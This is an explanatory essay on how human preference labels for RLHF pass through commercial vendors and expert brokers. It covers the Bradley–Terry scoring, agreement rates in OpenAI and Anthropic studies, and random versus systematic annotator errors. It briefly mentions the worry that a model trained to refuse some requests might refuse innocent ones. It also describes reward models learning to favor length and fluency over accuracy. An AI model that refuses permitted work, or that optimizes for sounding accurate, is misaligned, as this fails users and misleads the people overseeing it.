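# What is lost when human feedback is scaled through commercial data-labeling platforms

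## How does a human judgement become a training signal, and who handles it on the way?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and a model trained only this way will reproduce whatever that writing contains, including abuse and errors. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which they ask people which of the model's answers are better and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. The method suits qualities such as tact or clarity, which most people recognize on sight but no programmer can write down as a rule.

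AI developers buy most of these judgements. The buyer is the commissioning team, the researchers who decide what the training should reward. Annotators judge, rank, write or correct outputs for pay. The commissioning team usually reaches them through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their labels. Buying gives developers more labels, faster, from people with a wider range of languages and professions than any research team has. But each judgement passes through several people and companies before it reaches a model, and any of them can alter it.

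### From an opinion to a score

Annotators usually start by writing demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts that the model is trained to imitate. Writing is slow, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either, so most of classic RLHF relies on comparisons. Coyne (2026), in the philosophical study *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides this process into four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion. Second, if several annotators have ranked the same outputs, the designers combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the combined rankings are used to train a reward model, which can score any output. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

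A preference label is the record that an annotator judged one response better than another. It holds very little: A over B, usually with no reason attached. Turning thousands of such records into scores takes a statistical model, and the standard choice is one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses, then

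P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of 1.39 gives 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, and twice that gap gives 94%.

Training applies the formula in reverse, working from the labels to the scores. Each label adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, and the algorithm adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. With a gap of 1.39 in favor of A, a label for A adds 0.22 and a label for B adds 1.61. The label for B also pulls on the scores four times as hard. So if 80 of 100 annotators choose A and 20 choose B, the pulls cancel at a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. The result is the same whether the 20 slipped, didn't know enough to see that A was right, or preferred B, because the labels don't record why they chose it.

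From here on, the reward model stands in for the annotators, because it can score millions of answers that no person has read. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model toward whatever scored well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Without the penalty, language models tend to drift into odd text that scores high but that people don't like. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the same preference labels. Coyne holds that almost all of his analysis applies to them too.

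### Following one instruction down the chain

The following example is invented, but its route from judgement to training signal is an ordinary one. A commissioning team is tired of confident mistakes, so it instructs labelers to prefer the accurate answer. One prompt asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Answer A warns in two sentences that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and strain the kidneys. Answer B is long, warm and neatly organized, but it calls the combination harmless. The team would immediately choose A.

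The instruction goes first to a vendor, as an order for thousands of comparisons in specified subjects, by a set date and at a set price. The vendor cannot recruit directly for accuracy, but it can recruit for a proxy, such as a nursing degree or a pass on an entry test. The looser the requirement, the sooner the vendor can fill the order. Workers may also not learn what the work is for, since many developers keep their projects secret. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a worker who wrote prompts, ideal responses and grading criteria for Mercor, a large vendor, without knowing which developer she was working for or what the project was meant to achieve.

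Then someone writes the guidelines that tell annotators how to judge, and has to define "accurate". The writer must decide whether one false sentence outweighs three useful paragraphs, and whether an answer loses for leaving out a warning or only for stating something untrue. If the writer adds that good answers should also be helpful, B can win. The guidelines for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that annotators cannot tell from this instruction whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own sense of the words.

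Guidelines never settle every case, so a project lead interprets them from day to day. On InstructGPT, the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so there was barely any handover to a project lead. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist who worked for a leading AI lab through a vendor. The rubrics kept shifting, team leads rarely answered requests for clarification, and some of them posted "No DMs!" as their status. When questions go unanswered, the work continues and each annotator decides alone, so thirty annotators may resolve the same question in several ways.

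An annotator then reads A and B. If she knows the drugs, or has time to look them up, she picks A. Otherwise she can judge only by length, fluency and confidence, which all favor B. On the project that Bianet describes, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and work that ran over went unpaid. A reviewer may then check her label. One who knows some pharmacology can change a wrong choice to A, but one who relies on the line about helpfulness can reverse a correct choice, and an annotator who wants to stay on the project will remember what that reviewer liked. Some projects allow discussion. In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter describes waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk through a task with a reviewer.

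Aggregation then turns several annotators' labels into one training signal. If three people judged the pair and two chose A, a majority vote would record A and discard the third person's view that B was more convincing. A team could preserve that disagreement by passing on the fraction who chose A, two thirds. If two of the three had instead chosen B by guessing from style, the vote would have recorded B, with nothing to mark the label as doubtful.

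By the time a judgement reaches the reward model, only the choice between two answers is left. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to score answers by whatever features tend to accompany winning. If long, warm answers won often enough, length and warmth raise the score, and a team that asked for accuracy may end up with a language model that sounds accurate whether or not it is.

The accounts from Bianet, The Verge and Longreads come from a few workers on a few projects, so they show that such things happen but not how often. Estimating the rate requires comparing purchased labels with the commissioning team's own, and researchers have made some of these comparisons.

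### Whom the developer pays

The length of the chain depends on who does the labeling, and it is shortest for in-house staff. These employees and long-term contractors work with the research team and can ask the person who wrote an instruction what she meant. But a team of a few dozen people cannot cover forty languages and every branch of medicine, and people who work side by side may come to share blind spots.

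At the far end, in an open crowd marketplace, the buyer posts small tasks with a price on each, and any registered worker who qualifies can take them. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known example, promised businesses a "diverse, on-demand, scalable workforce" in its *FAQs*, and promised workers a choice among thousands of tasks. It paid a few cents a task and lasted 21 years, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's closing notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), its workers are also no longer available through SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labeling service. Much of the older research on crowd labels used Mechanical Turk, so its findings describe a way of buying judgements that has lost its main marketplace.

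Managed vendors select and train annotators, check the quality of their work and deliver labels to the buyer in bulk. Scale AI did this for years through its Remotasks platform, whose workers in Venezuela, Kenya and elsewhere did jobs such as outlining cars and streets in images. Expert brokers instead recruit people with credentials, such as lawyers, doctors, programmers and bankers. Bianet lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and micro1 among these brokers. Fortune (2026) described how applicants to Mercor submit a form and take an interview with an AI system, and Mercor's staff then review the interview.

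These categories overlap. Scale AI owns both Remotasks and Outlier. Snorkel AI's chief executive told Reuters that the company draws on tens of thousands of specialists but charges for the data they generate instead of their labor (CNA, *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*). A customer who buys a finished dataset may never communicate with anyone who made the judgements in it.

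### The trade in 2026, and the turn to rubrics

Expert brokering is now a large business, though its exact size is uncertain. *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026), by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimated that Handshake, a former job site for graduates, had annualized gross revenue of $1.1 billion in April 2026. It also gave figures of $1 billion for Mercor and, with less clear dates, $1.2 billion for Surge and $1.5 billion for Scale AI. Ali Ansari, who runs micro1, has put the whole market at $10 to 15 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*, though he has a commercial interest in the estimate.

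Mercor's finances are the best documented. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Sacra estimates that Mercor was taking in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October. Gross revenue overstates what Mercor keeps, because contractors reportedly receive 60 to 70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

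Mercor's claimed network is much larger than the workforce it reportedly pays each day. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, the post announcing Mercor's $20 billion valuation, chief executive Foody (2026) claims that the network has more than five million experts. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a day, about 0.6% of that number, and that they share more than $4 million, or about $133 each.

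The kind of work developers pay for has changed along with the amount they pay. A careful layperson can often rank two chatbot replies, but as models improved, developers sought harder material. Snorkel's experts now devise scenarios, tasks and grading rubrics, while AI systems do much of the checking. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for one task, which a person or a model uses to grade responses. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist might write: warns that the drugs interact, 5 points; mentions the kidneys, 3 points; advises the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist, 2 points. Answer A earns 8 out of 10. Answer B earns 2 if it advises seeing a doctor and 0 otherwise. The total can serve directly as the reward, without a pairwise comparison or a Bradley–Terry estimate.

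Fortune describes Mercor's contractors applying detailed rubrics to a model's attempts at small professional tasks, such as a financial memo or a legal brief. In an essay covered by Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), the Yale researcher Julián Posada describes cardiologists on Outlier who invent complex cases, review AI-written reports and rank the system's responses. He found Outlier advertising up to $180 an hour to American doctors and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of $400 an hour to lawyers. These are advertised rates, and few contractors probably work full days at the top of the range, since Mercor's average is $133 a day.

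A rubric moves the human judgement earlier in the chain. One pharmacist writes the list once, and a grading model may apply it a hundred thousand times. Her knowledge affects far more grades than it would through single comparisons, but so does anything she forgot. If she had left out the kidneys, no later vote among other annotators would have put them back. Researchers have only begun to test how this tradeoff works out.

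### What the annotator is there to do

We can tell what a training signal has lost only if we know what it should have been. Coyne argues that developers seldom specify this, and that annotators can play three different roles. In what he calls the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers and apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the two disagree, the designers are right by definition. In the evidence model, annotators know something the designers do not, either about a fact (is this dose correct?) or about what a community thinks (would people find this offensive?), and it would be irrational to ignore them. In the authority model, their verdict carries weight because they are a representative group that speaks for a public, much as a small legislature would.

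Published work contains examples of all three models. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and their selection process marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in a 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant, mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as the evidence model. His example of the authority model is "jury learning", a 2022 proposal in which the system's builder openly chooses which groups of annotators should decide an outcome, and in what proportion. These labels are Coyne's interpretation, based largely on how the papers describe themselves.

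Each part calls for a different way of buying and checking judgements:

| The annotator's part | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | What to do with a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' views | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers, or annotators with one another | Treat it as noise and take one verdict |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise | Compare annotators with one another | One verdict is usually enough |
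| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither comparison fits | Keep the proportions |
| Exercise authority for a public | A random, representative sample | Neither comparison fits | Majority rule is a starting point, and needs a moral defense |

When ten annotators split seven to three, how to read the split depends on what the team wanted from them. If it wanted copies of its own judgement, it should ask which side it would have taken, and the other side's labels are the loss. If it wanted the truth about a drug, the seven may be wrong, and the three may be the only pharmacists among the ten. If it wanted to know what the public finds offensive, the split itself is the finding, and a majority vote erases it. If the ten were supposed to speak for a public, the team should first ask how they came to be included.

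Coyne thinks that most mixtures of these parts undermine themselves, but makes an exception that covers the ibuprofen case. A team that asks for the accurate answer is still expressing a preference, but it wants the labels to track a fact. It should therefore choose annotators for their ability to judge that fact, even if they don't resemble the team. A broker that hires a cardiologist for her knowledge and then drops her for departing from the client's answer key has sold her labels as evidence while treating her as an extension of the client. If the developer then advertises the result as the independent judgement of doctors, Coyne would call that misattribution, because the experts appear responsible for bad answers while the developer keeps control.

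Authority over designers is the hardest thing to give annotators through a vendor. Coyne considers the objection that annotators cannot have this authority because they answer to the designers, and replies that governments set up independent agencies all the time. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but it does not describe current commercial data labeling very well. People who sign up for paid tasks are not a random sample of any public, and Outlier's terms, as Infobae quotes them, let the company close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason.

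Coyne proposes that designers stop using one pipeline to judge every quality. They would settle matters of style themselves, ask experts about dosages, sample a community about offensiveness and let a representative body decide politically controversial questions. This costs more than a single pool of annotators, and Coyne concedes that it leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict. The paper is an argument without measurements, and his suggestion that unclear instructions help explain why annotators so often disagree is a conjecture. Still, his argument means that a low agreement rate (the share of items on which two judges give the same label) cannot count as a loss until somebody has said whose judgement the labels were supposed to represent.

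## How closely do bought labels match the judgement of the people who commissioned them?

A team that buys labels as a substitute for its own judgement can test them by judging some of the same items and counting the matches. OpenAI's researchers did this repeatedly in the early years of RLHF. The lowest agreement they published came in 2019, when they sent instructions to a vendor and got labels back. A year later, six of the same researchers used that vendor again, along with two other sources of labor, but this time they trained the annotators themselves and stayed in contact with them. These annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

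### Contractors against a perfect judge

The earliest comparison had a correct answer to check the labels against, which the later ones lacked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used contractors' judgements to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. The contractors read a sentence or two about the task, watched pairs of clips a second or two long, and picked the one "in which better things happen". The games and simulators already kept score. The researchers hid the score from the learning system and used it to build a perfect judge for comparison, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

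On the robot tasks, a human label was worth between half and one perfect label. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as 5,500 perfect ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested three possible causes: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same training run inconsistently, and they worked at uneven times, so the labels bunched up on a narrow range of situations. The experiment could not separate these causes.

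The contractors' labels were sometimes more useful for training than the game's score. In Enduro, a racing game, a beginner that steers at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score. Contractors rewarded players for merely catching up with other cars, and the player trained on their labels beat one trained on the score.

Each human result comes from a single training run, while the curves for the perfect judge average three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little. The goals were also easy to convey ("pass as many cars as you can"). When the team wanted behavior that no score described, such as a robot doing backflips, the researchers made the comparisons themselves instead of using contractors. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

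### The summaries that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used labels bought from Scale AI, whose annotators picked the best of four versions of a text. In one task they were asked to pick the happiest continuation of a story, and in others the best summary of a Reddit post or news article. The researchers sent Scale short instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the work of the freelancers who did most of the labeling, as gold questions, which test annotators against a known answer. The known answer was therefore usually a consensus among Scale's own workers, although Scale sometimes also checked against a small number of the researchers' labels.

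Models trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time when they summarized Reddit posts and 98% of the time when they summarized news articles. Annotators preferred the model's summary to a human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The researchers concluded that the annotators had judged a different kind of quality from the one the researchers wanted to teach the model. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and annotators can check for copying very quickly. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from this model accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

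Afterwards, two of the researchers labeled a sample of 100 items that five annotators had already judged. Random choices among four options would match 25% of the time. The researchers matched each other 62% of the time on the happy stories and 61% on the Reddit summaries. A researcher and an annotator matched only 44% and 38% of the time. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 38% and 46%, which the appendix lists as the rates at which annotators matched one another.)

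The two tasks seem to have gone wrong in different ways. On the stories, annotators matched the researchers (44%) at least as often as they matched one another (38%), as we would expect if they were making scattered mistakes. On the Reddit summaries, they matched one another (46%) more often than they matched the researchers (38%), which suggests that they were following a rule the researchers didn't follow, perhaps checking for copying. The margins of error are wide enough that either gap could be chance. Still, a vendor grading these two batches by how often its workers agreed would have rated the summaries higher, even though the story labels matched the researchers' more often.

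### Training the annotators in person

For their next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed nearly everything about their relationship with annotators. The researchers first judged many pairs of summaries themselves, then hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement.

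Annotators were paid by the hour rather than per comparison. They could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and occasionally talked through disagreements with a researcher on a video call. Before comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. The team also sent the work out in large batches, whereas in 2019 it had collected labels continuously during training.

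The researchers measured agreement most carefully on one set of comparisons that they had labeled heavily themselves. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). The labels used to train the reward model matched researchers' judgement an estimated 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the strongest annotators on the easiest.

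The researchers also disagreed with one another. They chose the same summary about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, 80% on the easiest, and 95% where they had discussed the comparison. Discussion evidently settled most of their differences, either because one person had overlooked something or because one persuaded the other. A single researcher's first impression is therefore a poor standard for judging annotators, since an annotator who disagrees with it may still have picked the summary that the researchers would have agreed on after discussion.

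Stiennon and colleagues also found evidence that the annotators of 2019 had been partly right. Those annotators had preferred a crude summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the human-written one for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. In 2020, summaries copied this way did poorly on Reddit posts. The better-trained annotators still preferred them on news articles, so the researchers took 143 of those judgements and studied the 20 with the strongest preference. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The researchers generally agreed with the annotators. At least on news, some of the apparent mismatch was probably due to faults in the human-written summaries.

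### How to read an agreement rate

A 38% match among four options and a 73% match between two are hard to compare, because guessing alone produces different rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement rate and c is the rate that chance would produce, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With two options that win equally often, chance agreement (c) is 0.5, so 73% agreement gives a score of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.46. With four such options, c is 0.25.

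Agreement between researchers and annotators judging Reddit summaries, measured by kappa, rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020. Agreement among the researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, so the task was about as hard for them in both years. By 2020, the annotators agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. Kappa doesn't make four-way and two-way choices strictly comparable, and the summaries came from different models, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

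Kappa can also be low when the percentage of agreement is high. Suppose annotators mark nine in ten answers as harmless and the rest as harmful. Two people who assigned these labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. If real annotators agreed 90% of the time, their kappa would be only 0.44, slightly below the kappa for 73% agreement on balanced pairs.

We can also estimate how often each judge is right if we assume that there is a right answer, that both judges are equally good, and that their mistakes are independent. Two judges match when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, so q is about 0.84. In 100 comparisons, both would be right on about 70 and both wrong on about 3. A 73% match is therefore compatible with fairly good judges.

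The weak assumption here is that annotators make mistakes independently, and the 2020 data allow a rough test of it. When three annotators judged the same pair, their most common answer matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single annotators. By the same arithmetic, agreement would have risen to about 78% if the mistakes were fully independent, and not at all if all three annotators shared them. Most of the annotators' disagreements with the researchers on these summaries therefore look independent of one another. The test cannot detect mistakes that annotators and researchers shared, because their answers would match.

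### Screening for agreement

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended these methods from summaries to the whole range of requests that people sent to OpenAI's models. To train InstructGPT, they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. Candidates took a four-part test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and set soft cutoffs at 75% agreement.

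That 75% was a condition of hiring and does not measure how well the later training labels matched the researchers' judgement. Ouyang and colleagues instead highlighted how often their annotators agreed with one another, which was 72.6% of the time. They compared this with the 73% agreement among researchers on summaries. The annotators were about as consistent with one another as researchers had been on a different task, but they could still have favored different answers from the researchers.

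The team also hired a second group of annotators through the same vendors, without a screening test, to see whether people who had not produced the training data would also like the model. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened annotators, who had been selected for resembling the researchers. The unscreened group may have judged easier comparisons or relied on simpler cues that more of them shared.

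Labels could also differ from what the researchers ultimately wanted because of the researchers' own guidelines, rather than anything a vendor did. For the training data, the guidelines had annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about". They postponed the harder tradeoff because a model trained to refuse some requests might start refusing innocent ones. But an annotator who followed the training instructions perfectly would sometimes have rewarded an answer that the same researchers would later have marked down.

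### The case for a large, lightly filtered pool

Anthropic's researchers filtered much less. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), they gave their priority work to about 30 selected people, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held its "Masters" qualification. A wider group from Mechanical Turk mainly tried to provoke the model into bad behavior. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers picked workers who wrote well, expecting good writers to be good judges too. They did not remove workers for disagreeing with them.

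*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also gives an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's project and describes it as agreement among annotators. That description may be wrong, because the same passage says OpenAI chose annotators for their agreement with one another, when the screening test for InstructGPT measured agreement with the researchers. The 63% figure measures how varied the workers' judgements were if they were compared with one another, or how far the labels departed from the team's own view if they were compared with the researchers. On balanced pairs, where chance agreement is 50%, a 63% rate corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, which is low in either case.

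There is still a good argument for buying labels this way. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority answer is right about 84% of the time, which beats a single annotator who is right 80% of the time. Collecting more labels can also make up for lower quality. In the Atari experiments, training with 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as training with 3,300 perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36, at the US minimum wage, so the extra 2,200 labels cost about $16. Close supervision takes researchers' time, which is much harder to buy. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of annotators' time and a significant amount of their own time to produce about 65,000 comparisons.

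Their experience also suggests that filtering can waste useful labels. When they removed the annotators who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve. However, the annotators had already passed a test of agreement and received regular feedback, so this shows only that a second round of filtering was unnecessary, not what would have happened without any screening. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but still better to include than to leave out. The team usually collected one label per comparison, even though three would have been more reliable, because it preferred to cover more comparisons.

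A big pool is also attractive for its variety. A team that admits only people who agree with it will tend to exclude those who notice what it has missed, which matters most when the team wants new evidence. But light filtering doesn't guarantee variety. Anthropic's annotators were largely white, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. And although half of the selected group came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, the Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, because they chose to take on more tasks and were paid per task, which rewarded speed.

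Whether extra labels really cancel the mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes they are, which the next section takes up.

### Later measurements

*BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, suggests that researchers don't always have to deal with annotators directly. A vendor, AIJet Data, managed the 70 full-time annotators, who had no direct contact with the researchers. Early on, the two groups disagreed about whether an incorrect answer should count as harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers decided that their own criteria were too simple and changed their approach, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

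The researchers accepted a batch only if agreement on the inspected part reached 90%, a threshold they chose partly because full agreement would not have been "commercially viable" for the vendor. The improvement shows that a team can correct a misunderstanding through an intermediary if it inspects the work and rewrites its own instructions. Assigning safety labels is a different task from choosing the better of two answers, so the 90% does not mean these annotators outperformed OpenAI's.

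Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected new judgements of 720 items from Anthropic's dataset without using a vendor. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science judged the items, two students to an item, after an hour of training and with deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality". They could choose either response or neither. The two students judging an item gave the same answer 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.

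That figure looks worse than the earlier ones because the students could choose neither. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either judge was indifferent. Doing the same here gives about 72%, calculated from the published shares, which is close to the rate among InstructGPT's screened annotators. The study did not compare the students' choices with Anthropic's original labels, so it does not show how accurate those labels were. It suggests that roughly this much disagreement arises even when nobody is working through a vendor or being paid by the task.

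Dsouza and Kovatchev also had the same students score each response separately, from 1 to 5, at a different time. The preference implied by a student's scores matched their directly stated preference only 60% of the time. By this strict measure, students agreed with themselves hardly more often than with each other, although kappa was somewhat higher for self-agreement, at 0.50. Part of the gap between a bought label and the team's judgement may therefore come from how the team words the question.

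### What the comparisons cannot separate

The table gives the main agreement rates, with kappa in parentheses. Except in the last row, kappa assumes that each option wins equally often.

| Study and task | Annotators with researchers | Annotators with one another | Researchers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happiest of 4 stories | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) | 62% (0.49) |
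| Ziegler and colleagues, best of 4 Reddit summaries | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of 2 summaries, heavily checked set | 77% (0.54) | – | 73% (0.46) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of 2 summaries, training labels | 73% (0.46) | 72% (0.44) | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened annotators | about 75% to be hired | 72.6% (0.45) | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened annotators | – | 77.3% (0.55) | – |
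| Dsouza and Kovatchev, A, B or neither | – | 59% (0.40, weighted) | – |

The sharp rise in the second column between 2019 and 2020 is consistent with the idea that close contact makes up for what is lost through a vendor. Scale supplied annotators in both years, so the vendor's involvement cannot by itself explain the poor result of 2019. But the researchers changed the training, the instructions, the timing of the work and the number of options all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Comparisons across the other studies are weaker still, because the tasks, pay and years differ too.

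The researchers' labels are also an imperfect standard. Ziegler and colleagues often judged their models' outputs themselves during development, because they trusted their own honesty, but felt uneasy about publishing the results. People who built a model may want it to look good, and they know what it is supposed to do.

Isolating the vendor's effect would take a controlled experiment. A team could randomly assign annotators to two groups with the same items, guidelines and hourly pay. One group would work through a vendor that checked them with gold questions, and the other could ask the researchers questions. The team would then compare both groups' labels with answers the researchers had already agreed on through discussion. None of these studies ran that experiment, and none measured the expert work that Mercor and its competitors now sell.

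## When do labeling errors average out, and when does the model learn them?

Two batches of labels can be equally accurate and still train very different models, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. Random errors are occasional mistakes in no particular direction, and they cancel out as labels accumulate. If many annotators share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, the errors are systematic, and extra labels only make the habit easier for the model to learn. An accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so a team that knows only that 68% of its labels are right can't tell what it would gain by buying more.

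### The arithmetic of random slips

Suppose annotators would choose the better of two answers with probability p, but a share e of all labels then come out reversed because someone misclicked or lost concentration. A label favors the better answer if the annotator chose it and didn't slip, or if she chose the worse one and did:

observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 68%. Subtracting one half from each side shows what the slips do to the better answer's lead:

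observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Labeling errors shrink the better answer's lead, in this example to 0.6 of its original size, but the better answer stays ahead as long as e is below one half. The gap in Bradley–Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Chance variation in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². That is about 2.8 times as many labels at e = 0.2, 6 times at 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. (The formula fits close pairs best. Lopsided pairs need a larger multiple, but of a much smaller number.)

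Teams often collect only one label per pair of answers, so most of the averaging happens across pairs. Over thousands of comparisons, labeling errors unrelated to any feature of the answers also cancel out.

A team that knows the error rate e can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) that subtracts the expected contribution of reversed labels and divides the result by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.5 the divisor is zero, and the labels carry no information for the model to learn. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic released from its helpful-and-harmless project. Such estimates depend on what counts as the right answer.

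The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *CleanRM* (2026) disputes this, giving the example of annotators who value emotional validation and may therefore choose the worse answer much more often on some prompts than on others. Uneven error rates distort the gaps between scores, and the worse answer gets the higher score on any kind of pair where the error rate exceeds half.

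### Two pools with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical pools of annotators must pick the more accurate of two answers. In the careless pool, everyone chooses correctly 80% of the time, but a random fifth of their choices are recorded in reverse, so 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels are right. In the length pool, 60% of annotators are right 80% of the time and the other 40% always pick the longer answer. This pool is right 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 88% of the time when the accurate answer is longer, but only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time when it is shorter. If the pairs divide evenly between these cases, 68% of the length pool's labels are right too.

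More labels correct the careless pool's errors. If 101 of its annotators vote on a pair, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. With the length pool, extra votes make the team more certain of the wrong answer when that answer is longer. The majority is then right about 34% of the time with 101 votes, 10% with 1,001 and almost never with 10,001.

| | Careless pool | Length pool |
|---|---|---|
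| Labels right, accurate answer longer | 68% | 88% |
| Labels right, inaccurate answer longer | 68% | 48% |
| Labels right overall | 68% | 68% |
| Two annotators agree | 56% | 64% |
| Points a reward model gives for accuracy | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Points a reward model gives for being longer | 0 | 1.04 |

The last two rows assume a reward model that detects both qualities and adds up their points. To fit the length pool's labels, it has to give length slightly more points than accuracy.

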